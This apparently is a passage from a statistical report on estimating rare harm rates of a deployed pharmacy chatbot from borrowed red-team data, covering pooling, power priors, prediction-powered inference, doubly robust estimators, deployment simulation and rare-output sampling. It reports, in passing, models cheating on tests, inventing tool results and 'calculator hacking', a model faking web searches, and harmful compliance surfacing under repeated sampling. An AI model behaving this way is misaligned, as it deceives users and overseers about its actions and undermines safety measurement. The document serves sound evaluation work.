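In **test-then-pool**, researchers test whether the old and new controls differ. They pool the two groups if the test finds no significant difference, and otherwise use only the new controls. Chiam, König and Posch (2026) study this rule with a test at the 10% level in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*.

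If the borrowed rate of 0.00059 is right, the chance of two or more harmful conversations among the pharmacy's 500 is 3.6%. A reasonable test would therefore reject the borrowed data when there are two or more, and otherwise pool it with the target data. In the hidden-purpose example, the company would pool 77% of the time and report about a third of the true rate. The rest of the time it would use the target data alone and report at least 0.4%, more than twice the true rate.

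**Power priors.** Instead of accepting or rejecting the old data, a power prior discounts them. It raises their likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1, which is roughly like keeping a fraction a of the old patients. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, give the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. If the old data contain x harmful and y harmless cases, the prior for the harm rate is

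Beta(a × x + c, a × y + d),

where Beta(c, d) describes beliefs before any data. With c = d = 1, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

The table applies this to the pharmacy, treating the weighted source as 10,000 conversations of which 5.9 are harmful. This understates the source's precision for this harm but keeps the arithmetic simple. None of the 500 target conversations is harmful.

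| Power a | Borrowed conversations kept | Estimated harm rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |

The upper limit varies more than fivefold with the power a, and the target data are almost no use for choosing a. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls this difficulty the main criticism of the method. The starting beliefs also matter far more than usual, because setting c to 1 is like adding one harmful conversation, when 1,000 borrowed conversations contribute only 0.59 harmful ones.

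**Robust mixtures.** Other methods use the new data to determine how much to borrow. In a robust mixture prior, the analyst assigns a probability to the old data being irrelevant, in which case every rate is again equally likely. Chiam and colleagues use 10%. Suppose the pharmacy does the same and then finds three harmful conversations among its 500. Although this rate is ten times the borrowed one, the probability that the old data are relevant rises from 90% to about 97%.

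This happens because the alternative is so implausible. If every rate is equally likely, the company should expect about 250 harmful conversations, and the borrowed rate seems accurate by comparison. The method can protect against the errors that matter here only if the alternative concentrates on rates such as 0.1% to 1%.

Chiam and colleagues point out that neither test-then-pool nor the robust mixture can strictly control the false positive rate. They also warn against choosing old trials after seeing their results. If three trials had response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, dropping the last would lower the average from 20% to 17.5%, and researchers can often give a respectable reason for dropping it, such as the age of the data. In their simulations of small trials, the more flexible ways of picking favourable trials exaggerated the treatment effect by two to three percentage points under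 test-then-pool. A developer should likewise choose its red-team sets before looking at their harm rates.

Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, conclude that borrowing typically cannot make a trial more likely to detect a real effect if the researchers insist on strict control of false positives. For the pharmacy, a false positive would be declaring an unsafe chatbot safe. If the company wants a guarantee against this error no matter how misleading the source is, it can expect little or no benefit from borrowing, because the benefit depends on assuming that source and target are alike.

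### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small graded sample with cheap predictions for a larger ungraded one. The pharmacy could have an AI judge predict the pharmacists' verdicts on all its target conversations. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator, which in the report's terms is

λ × (average prediction over ungraded target) + average over graded target of (Y − λ × prediction).

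The second part uses the pharmacists' grades to correct the judge's errors. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is. With the best λ, it is at least as precise as an estimate from the graded sample alone.

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. Harmless conversations are so common that the judge flags 0.153% of the target, two and a half times the harm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for λ = 1. With 500 graded and 20,000 ungraded conversations, the standard error is 0.0015, larger than the 0.0011 without the judge.

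The 500 conversations are too few to correct reliably for the judge's false alarms. There is a 61% chance that they contain no false alarm, in which case the false alarms in the logs go uncorrected. A single false alarm among the 500 lowers the estimated harm rate by 0.002, which makes it negative. With λ = 1, the judge improves precision only if it disagrees with the pharmacists less often than harm occurs, which is in about one in 1,700 conversations.

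The best λ here is 0.34, which reduces the standard error to 0.0009. But the company would have to estimate λ from how well the judge's verdicts match the pharmacists'. If none of the 500 conversations is harmful, the estimated relationship and λ are both zero, so the method returns the target-only estimate of zero.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few labels, and requires at least 15 labelled items. The pharmacy has 500, but for a rare harm the number of harmful items matters more, and the pharmacy expects only 0.3 harmful items among its 500.

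The predictions could come from a model trained on the borrowed data instead of from an AI judge. If that model learned the exact risk of each kind of conversation, the standard error would fall only from 0.00109 to 0.00106. Even among misuse attempts, 95% end safely, and knowing the kind of conversation helps little in predicting which ones will not.

In *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference*, Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026) extend the method to several sources, using density ratios when the sources' inputs differ from the target's. They correct each source's predictions with the graded target set, then choose the mixture with the smallest estimated confidence region. If the pharmacy's 500 conversations are all harmless, the interval from the target data alone has an estimated width of zero, so this rule would select it and use none of the sources.

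### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator also starts with predictions for the ungraded target conversations, but it corrects them with the 10,000 source grades instead of the 500 target grades. Let m(x) be the predicted risk and ŵ(x) the estimated weight:

estimate = target mean of m(X) + source mean of ŵ(X) × [Y − m(X)].

If m is right, the differences Y − m(X) average zero for every kind of input, so wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the second term removes whatever error m causes in the first. When both are wrong, an identity that Shi and colleagues use gives the remaining error:

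source mean of [w(X) − ŵ(X)] × [m(X) − h(X)].

Suppose the pharmacy gives misuse attempts the faulty weight of 0.0376 instead of 0.025, and its model predicts a risk of 0.04 for them instead of 0.05. The model alone gives a harm rate of 0.00049, which is 17% too low, and weighting alone gives 0.00084, which is 43% too high. The combination gives

0.00049 + 0.40 × 0.0376 × (0.05 − 0.04) ≈ 0.00064,

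which is about 9% too high. The weight is off by half and the predicted risk by a fifth, so the remaining error is about a tenth of the harm from misuse.

The doubly robust estimator also helps when the weights are learned slowly. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) explains that a weighted average includes the error of its estimated density ratio, which often shrinks more slowly than ordinary sampling error. The doubly robust estimator multiplies that error by the error of the model that predicts the results. If each shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, their product shrinks with the square root. With a sample of 10,000, that means an error of roughly 1% instead of 10%.

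The pharmacy would gain protection but almost no precision, since the standard error would still be about 0.00009. It would also have to learn m from about 200 harmful source conversations. If m predicts no harm anywhere, the formula reduces to plain weighting. The estimator offers no protection when the weights and predictions both miss the same factor. In the hidden-purpose example, both can be exactly right for each of the three kinds of conversation, and the estimate is still a third of the true rate.

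*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) tests the estimator on ratings of chatbot conversations. It estimates the average rating in a target population from ratings in a source population with different conversations and raters. Some source raters did not complete their ratings, so the weights had to correct for that too. The outcome model had "persona ratings" as an extra input, which a language model produces by imitating a human rater with given characteristics.

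One experiment used 1,000 real conversations from the PRISM dataset. PRISM's researchers had asked users to discuss controversial topics in the source conversations but had given no such guidance for the target conversations. The outcome was helpfulness, rated from 1 to 100. GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings, 50 for each conversation, so this experiment did not test agreement with people.

The other experiment used 300 conversations from DICES, each with 25 real human ratings of harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. Safety experts had marked the source conversations as containing one type of harm and the more complex target conversations as containing several. In both experiments, Guerdan and colleagues varied how far the source differed from the target, how many ratings were missing and how closely the persona ratings followed the human ones. They ran 40 trials per setting and checked how often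 each method's 95% interval contained the true average.

| Method | PRISM: average error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: average error | DICES: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted source mean | 1.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Outcome model alone | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Recalibrated version (RePPI) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
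| Doubly robust, classical | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust, Riesz | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Weighting alone had a larger error than no weighting in both experiments. On PRISM, its error was a quarter of the scale. One possible reason is that the weighted average was not self-normalised. If ratings average 70, weights that average 0.64 instead of 1 are enough to cause an error of 25 points.

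The two doubly robust versions differ in how they obtain the weights. The classical version fits one model for the density ratio and another for the chance that a rater completes the task, then divides the first by the second. The other version learns the combined weight directly with the Riesz loss. It had the smallest error and the best coverage in both experiments, although on DICES its intervals missed the true average 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The two prediction-powered methods assume that source and target come from the same distribution, which was deliberately not the case in these experiments.

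Persona ratings from real models were less accurate than most of the artificial ones. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ratings on DICES at 0.43, and GPT-4o Mini's at 0.23. Coverage was better with GPT-5. The Riesz version reached valid coverage in both experiments when the correlation was at least 0.65.

This is the strongest published evidence for combining weights with an outcome model on chatbot data, but the study estimated average ratings, not the rates of rare events. Every rating on a scale of 1 to 4 gives some information about the average. At the pharmacy, 99.94% of target conversations would get the same grade. An error of 0.02 would be excellent on the DICES scale, but it would be 34 times the pharmacy's harm rate. The study also assumed that the same rater would give the same conversation the same rating in both populations, so it did not test the covariate-shift assumption.

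**Several graded sources.** A developer may have a few expert grades from one place and many automated grades from another. In their August 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues combine two such sources with an ungraded target, and give each source its own density ratio. They measure how well a score learned from the automated labels would separate the cases experts would grade positive from those they would grade negative in the target, but they do not estimate a harm rate.

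The automated labels mainly affect cases near the score's cut-off, where a small error can move a case to the other side. The method therefore corrects the score with labels near the cut-off, which greatly reduces the useful sample. In one simulation with 4,000 expert labels, 16,000 automated labels and 80,000 target inputs, the automated labels gave the correction an effective sample size of only about 700. The 95% intervals contained the truth 93% to 96% of the time with the corrections and 10% to 30% of the time without them.

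Shi and colleagues also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. They used 2,816 early human preferences and 3,590 later verdicts from AI judges, and their target was 1,499 still later conversations. They estimated that the score would rank a random positive case above a random negative one 84.8% of the time, with an interval from 81.4% to 88.1%. On human preferences they had held back, two versions of the score did so 81.0% and 81.2% of the time, just below the interval. This is only a rough check, because the interval is for an idealised score and the two figures are for particular fitted ones. Their other real dataset was about incomes above $50,000, so the outcome was not rare in either dataset.

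### What 500 target grades can validate

Keeping the 500 target conversations out of the estimate and using them to check it would provide only a weak check. Finding no failures in them is compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%, so the borrowed estimate of 0.059% could pass even if the true rate were 0.2% or 0.5%.

Oberst and colleagues show that the check is so weak because estimating the borrowing bias is at least as hard as estimating the harm rate from target data alone. The natural estimate of the bias is B − T, and if B and T are independent, its variance is V_B + V_T, which is never less than V_T. If 500 conversations were enough to validate the borrowed rate, the company would have little need for it, because those conversations would already give a good estimate of the harm rate.

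The check does work for more common outcomes. Suppose the borrowed estimate is 2% and the true rate is 4%. The company would expect 10 harmful conversations and would get about 20. If it raises the alarm at 16 or more, it has about an 85% chance of detecting the problem, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The pharmacists would have to grade about 17,000 conversations to detect a doubling of the pharmacy's actual rate equally reliably.

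A small target set can still refute a borrowed estimate. If the true rate is 0.00059, three harmful conversations among 500 would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the company should take such a result seriously. Finding fewer than three, however, would not confirm the estimate.

The company could also check a milder and more common failure, such as leaving out a recommended warning. If the estimated rate is 10% from the weighted source data but 20% from the target sample, either the weights or the covariate-shift assumption must be wrong. Agreement would be less informative, because most of the serious harm comes from misuse attempts and the 500 conversations contain about five of those.

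### Sensitivity analysis

Since the data cannot establish that the risks are equal, the company can ask how unequal they would have to be to change its decision. Suppose that for every input the risk in the target is at most G times the risk in the source, and at least 1/G times. Multiplying by the target shares and adding up gives

(borrowed rate) / G ≤ target harm rate ≤ G × (borrowed rate),

before sampling error. With G = 2 the pharmacy's rate lies between 0.0003 and 0.0012, and with G = 5 between 0.0001 and 0.003.

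If the company can accept a harm rate of up to 0.2%, its conclusion holds for any G up to 0.002 / 0.00059, or about 3.4. Allowing for sampling error in the borrowed rate lowers this limit to about 2.7. In the experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 described earlier, one added line changed the cheating rate almost fivefold, so a conclusion that holds only up to 2.7 is not very secure. The clean target sample rules out only overall factors above about ten.

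Oberst and colleagues do something similar for a simulated medical study. They express the bias as the strength of a hidden factor that affects both who receives a treatment and how patients fare, and find that their combined estimate still helps when the factor's influence is moderate. A safety team can learn more about plausible values of G by running the same prompts under both system prompts, or with and without cues that reveal a test, and measuring how much the risk changes.

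Multiplying by a factor G cannot raise an estimate of zero, which is a serious weakness when harms are rare. The source contains 4,500 ordinary questions, none of which led to harm, so their estimated risk stays at zero however large G is. But by the rule of three, their true risk in the source could be as high as 3/4,500. Since they make up 90% of the target, they could add 0.0006 to the harm rate, which would double it. The company should therefore apply G to an upper limit for each kind of conversation instead of to the estimate. Adding the allowance for ordinary questions alone gives 0.0012, and multiplying by G = 2 gives an upper limit of 0.0024, or 0.24%, which is already above the acceptable 0.2%. Kinds of conversation that are missing from the source need a separate allowance, because they have no measured risk to multiply.

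## Sampling and simulation that avoid estimated weights

A company that has inputs from its own deployment may not need to reuse results from another one. It can run its current model on those inputs, under its current system prompt, and grade the new answers. Because the inputs and the model both match the deployment, the company has no weights to estimate, and grading is the only scarce resource.

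Reusing evaluations from another deployment still makes sense when grading needs experts or the new deployment is too recent to have logs. It can also suit outside auditors, who usually can't read the logs, and companies that can't afford to hire skilled red-teamers again.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tested this kind of rerunning and call it deployment simulation. They took real conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to and including one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share they flagged became the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders checked production conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It leaves out business customers' conversations and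 any with attached files, so even OpenAI could not simulate all of its traffic.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. The team registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts described earlier. Some of its forecasts of the rate itself were also close. For example, it predicted most of the rise in misstated or invented tool results mentioned earlier, forecasting 198.2 per 100,000 turns when the actual rate was 206.8.

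Overall, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The simulation did better than this assumption on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer worried mainly about sudden changes would still find the simulation useful, but can't know beforehand which categories will change.

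The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but production had 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation, which used GPT-5.2's inputs, with the rerun described earlier, which used GPT-5.4's own inputs. The difference between those two runs comes from the inputs, a change in p_T(x). The difference between the rerun and production comes from the simulated environment, a change in h(x).

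The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Weighting corrects only for a change in inputs, so it could have done little to improve the worst forecasts. This finding concerns successive models in one product, where users' requests change fairly slowly. Inputs in a red-team set differ far more from those in a deployment.

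Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce because their responses depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, one language model simulated the tools' responses, and another tried to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

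Rerunning a model on real inputs can also reveal a harm that nobody was grading for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of a simulated deployment would have caught it before release. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods, alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits.

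### What a mismatched source costs

Williams and colleagues also tried the simulation with inputs from outside OpenAI's recent traffic. They had three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and used the resulting rates as forecasts without weighting them. On average, these forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

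Both averages include errors from the simulated environment, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the inputs. Even so, a factor of 2.44 is much smaller than the factor of 34 by which the pharmacy's unweighted source overstated the harm rate. For estimating a rate in ordinary use, a public set of ordinary chats, even one several years old, may be a much better starting point than a recent red-team set. It would be worth testing whether domain-classifier weights bring 2.44 closer to 1.75, and OpenAI has everything needed to do so, including the true production rates.

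Neither kind of input helps much with the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for this in the estimate.

### Choosing which target conversations to grade

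The same idea works when the pharmacy has more conversations than it can grade. It could have an inexpensive model score all 20,000 logged conversations for signs of danger, then give the suspicious ones a higher chance of being graded. Because the pharmacy sets these chances, it knows the weights exactly, as did the designers of the surveys that Horvitz and Thompson studied. Overlap holds as long as every conversation has some chance of being graded.

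Let N be the number of logged conversations, π_i the probability that the company selects conversation i, and Y_i its grade. The estimate is

(1/N) × sum over graded conversations of Y_i / π_i.

Conversation i enters the sum with probability π_i and contributes Y_i / π_i when included, so its average contribution is π_i × Y_i / π_i = Y_i. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even if the danger scores are poor.

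Suppose the pharmacists can grade another 500 conversations and the scores separate the three kinds perfectly:

| Kind of conversation | Logged | Graded | Weight (1/π) | Expected harmful among graded | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 18,000 | 100 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous dosage questions | 1,800 | 200 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 200 | 200 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
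| Total | 20,000 | 500 | | 10.2 | 11.8 |

Dividing 11.8 by 20,000 gives 0.00059, the true harm rate. The relative standard error is about 43%, compared with 184% for 500 conversations chosen at random, so grading these 500 gives about the same precision as grading 9,000 random ones. The borrowed source has a smaller relative standard error, 15%, but that figure assumes equal risks in both places and accurate weights, and the designed sample needs neither assumption.

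The size of the log limits how precise this design's estimate can be. If the pharmacists graded every misuse attempt, every dosage question and 100 ordinary questions (2,100 in total), the relative error would be 29%, the same as if they graded the whole log.

Concentrating on suspicious conversations leaves fewer grades for ordinary questions. With only 100 ordinary questions graded and none harmful, the rule of three limits their harm rate to 3%, so they could add up to 2.7 percentage points to the overall harm rate. A random sample of 500 with no harm found would have limited the overall rate to 0.6%. The pharmacy should therefore keep its original 500 random grades, which include about 450 ordinary questions and help protect it against harms that the danger scores were not built to find.

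Imperfect scores are a more serious problem. Suppose they miss half the misuse attempts, so that 100 are hidden among 18,000 ordinary questions. The pharmacists grade the 100 attempts that the scores found, 200 dosage questions and 200 of the remaining 18,100 conversations. Each conversation graded in this last group has a weight of 90.5. About 95% of the time, the group contains no harmful conversation, and the estimate averages 0.00034, little more than half the true rate. In the other 5% of samples, each harmful conversation in the group adds 90.5 / 20,000, or about 0.0045, which is nearly eight times the true rate. Known weights make the estimate unbiased, but it can still depend on one or two rare, heavily weighted conversations.

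The company has to draw conversations at random and record each one's probability of selection. If it grades only the 500 most suspicious conversations, the rest have no chance of selection, and it has to estimate weights again. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, selected audio clips in several non-random ways, then tried to correct for the selection with weights estimated by logistic regression. In small samples chosen for variety, the weights brought the estimated accuracy close to the true value. When they selected the clips on which the audio model was least confident, the weights corrected nothing, and when they selected the most typical clip from each cluster, the weights overcorrected.

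### How large the gains are in practice

The pharmacy's eighteenfold gain depends on scores that sort conversations perfectly. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, measured the gain with realistic scores on six classification tasks. They divided the inputs into groups, called strata, and gave each stratum labels in proportion to its size. Within a stratum, they labelled inputs with a high score for likely error more often and weighted the results to compensate. The table shows how many labels on randomly chosen inputs each of their labels was worth.

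| Task | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Private company data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private company data | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

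A figure below 1 means the design did worse than random selection. Sampling by the scores alone did worse than random on the breast cancer data, and the combined method recovered the loss. But the combined method was not the best on the company data with 2,500 labels. Adding strata removes the variation between groups, but it also forces the labels into proportion with group size, even when sampling by the scores alone would have put more labels in a small, error-prone group.

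Proportional allocation would be a poor choice for the pharmacy. Only 5 of its 500 grades would go to misuse attempts, and stratifying by kind of conversation would improve on a random sample by just 4%. The classical alternative, Neyman allocation, gives each stratum grades in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro avoid it because nobody knows the standard deviations before grading, but a pharmacy with red-team results could make a reasonable guess. Using borrowed data this way is safer than reweighting them, because a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

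None of the six tasks involved a language model, and the lowest error rate among them was more than seven times the pharmacy's harm rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists several recent attempts to apply such designs to language models, including one that approximates Neyman allocation.

### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A harm can be rare because few users send the input that causes it, as with the forged prescriptions discussed earlier, or because the chatbot seldom gives a harmful answer to a common input, such as an ambiguous dosage question. Running the chatbot a thousand times on a dosage question could reveal a risk that a single answer would almost certainly miss. The same number of runs on a forged prescription would just confirm that the chatbot fails half the time.

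Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

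Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the outputs. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this less safe version, and weight each answer by how much more or less probable it is under the original model. If p and q are the probabilities of answer y under the original and altered models, the risk for input x is

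average over answers from the altered model of [p(y given x) / q(y given x)] × Y.

The formula applies the same weighting identity to outputs instead of inputs. The weights are exact because both models supply the probability of every token they generate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to get matching results, and could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

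If the model answers a dosage question harmfully one time in 1,000, the pharmacy would need to sample about 10,000 answers directly to expect ten harmful ones. With the same gain, it would need 500 to 1,000 answers. Each answer still needs a grade, so the method suits harms that an automated grader can recognise. It also requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

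The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues guarantee this in principle by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities, but a sample of practical size may still miss some kinds of harmful answers.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this to be a problem in practice. They study models given extra training to write secure code. Their method exaggerates the difference between an earlier and a later version of the model until insecure code becomes common, then extrapolates the failure rate back to the real model. It needs about 1,000 graded answers, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. They also reweighted the same answers, so the two approaches can be compared directly. The table gives the ratio of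 each estimate to the direct count in five of their tests, where a ratio of 1 means the two match.

| Share of the real model's failures that also appeared in the exaggerated sample | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.52 | 1.05 |

Reweighting worked well when the sample contained nearly all the ways the real model fails. Otherwise, its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate the shares in the first column only because they had counted the real model's failures directly, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Extrapolation avoided the worst errors but relies on the trend staying straight. Pernice and Aranguri, who used a similar trend in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), call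 the straight line an empirical observation that may not hold elsewhere. Their 30-fold reduction in rollouts was for distinguishing prompts that sometimes cause harm from prompts that practically never do, which is easier than measuring a rate.

**Sampling from the original model.** *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model rather than an altered one. The method pauses the model at intervals while it writes many answers at once. It makes extra copies of partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm, keeps fewer of the others, and adjusts the weights to match. The estimate is unbiased however the answers to copy are chosen, but its precision depends on choosing them well. In the main test, where the true probability was about one in 80,000, the best version was as precise as direct sampling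 with about twice as many samples. When the choices were random, the method was only as precise as direct sampling with less than a fifth as many samples.

The new method's main advantage appears when the definition of harm changes, as it would if a pharmacy's experts later decided that omitting a warning also counts as harm. In one test, the researchers broadened the definition after sampling and reused the same answers. Estimates from two methods whose samples targeted the old definition were then about 60% off, while those from most versions of the new method were within about 2%.

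All three methods estimate h(x) for an input that someone has already written down, so they do not supply missing inputs. The harm rate also depends on p_T(x), and sampling more outputs does not show which inputs customers send. Angell and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with a noticeable chance of failure and left a realistic model of ordinary users for future work.

They also found that rephrasing a harmful request often changed its risk by several orders of magnitude, even when the rephrasing wasn't meant to make the request more effective. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the risk went from 0.0002 to 0.45. A precise estimate for one phrasing can therefore be a very poor guide to the risk from customers who ask for the same thing in their own words.

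### Collecting the missing inputs

If the source lacks a type of input, the company has to get examples of it. In the earlier example, parents who had given a child an adult medicine accounted for 0.2% of the target. If the pharmacists find and grade all 40 or so of these parents' conversations in the log and none is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the risk. These conversations could then add at most 0.002 × 0.075 = 0.00015 to the harm rate, compared with 0.002 when their risk was unknown.

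The pharmacists could also write 300 similar questions and have the chatbot answer them. If all the answers are safe, the limit on the added harm falls to 0.00002. But this limit depends on the assumption that the pharmacists' questions are as dangerous as the parents' own. Pharmacists know which details matter, so they may include the child's weight or the strength of the tablet, which a frightened parent would leave out. The assumption would be more believable if the pharmacists based the new questions on the 40 real ones and copied their omissions.

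A new feature makes this problem harder. If the pharmacy lets customers upload photographs of their pills, no earlier conversation will contain one. Williams and colleagues warn that when a model's new abilities bring risks that old inputs do not trigger, even skewed sampling with a correction is not enough. The company could have testers upload 300 photographs before launch. If none leads to harm, the risk per photograph is probably below 1%. But the company would still have to guess how many customers will use the feature. If 5% of them do, photographs could raise the harm rate by as much as 0.0005, nearly doubling it. Releasing the feature to a few customers first would show how often people use it and what kinds of photographs they send.
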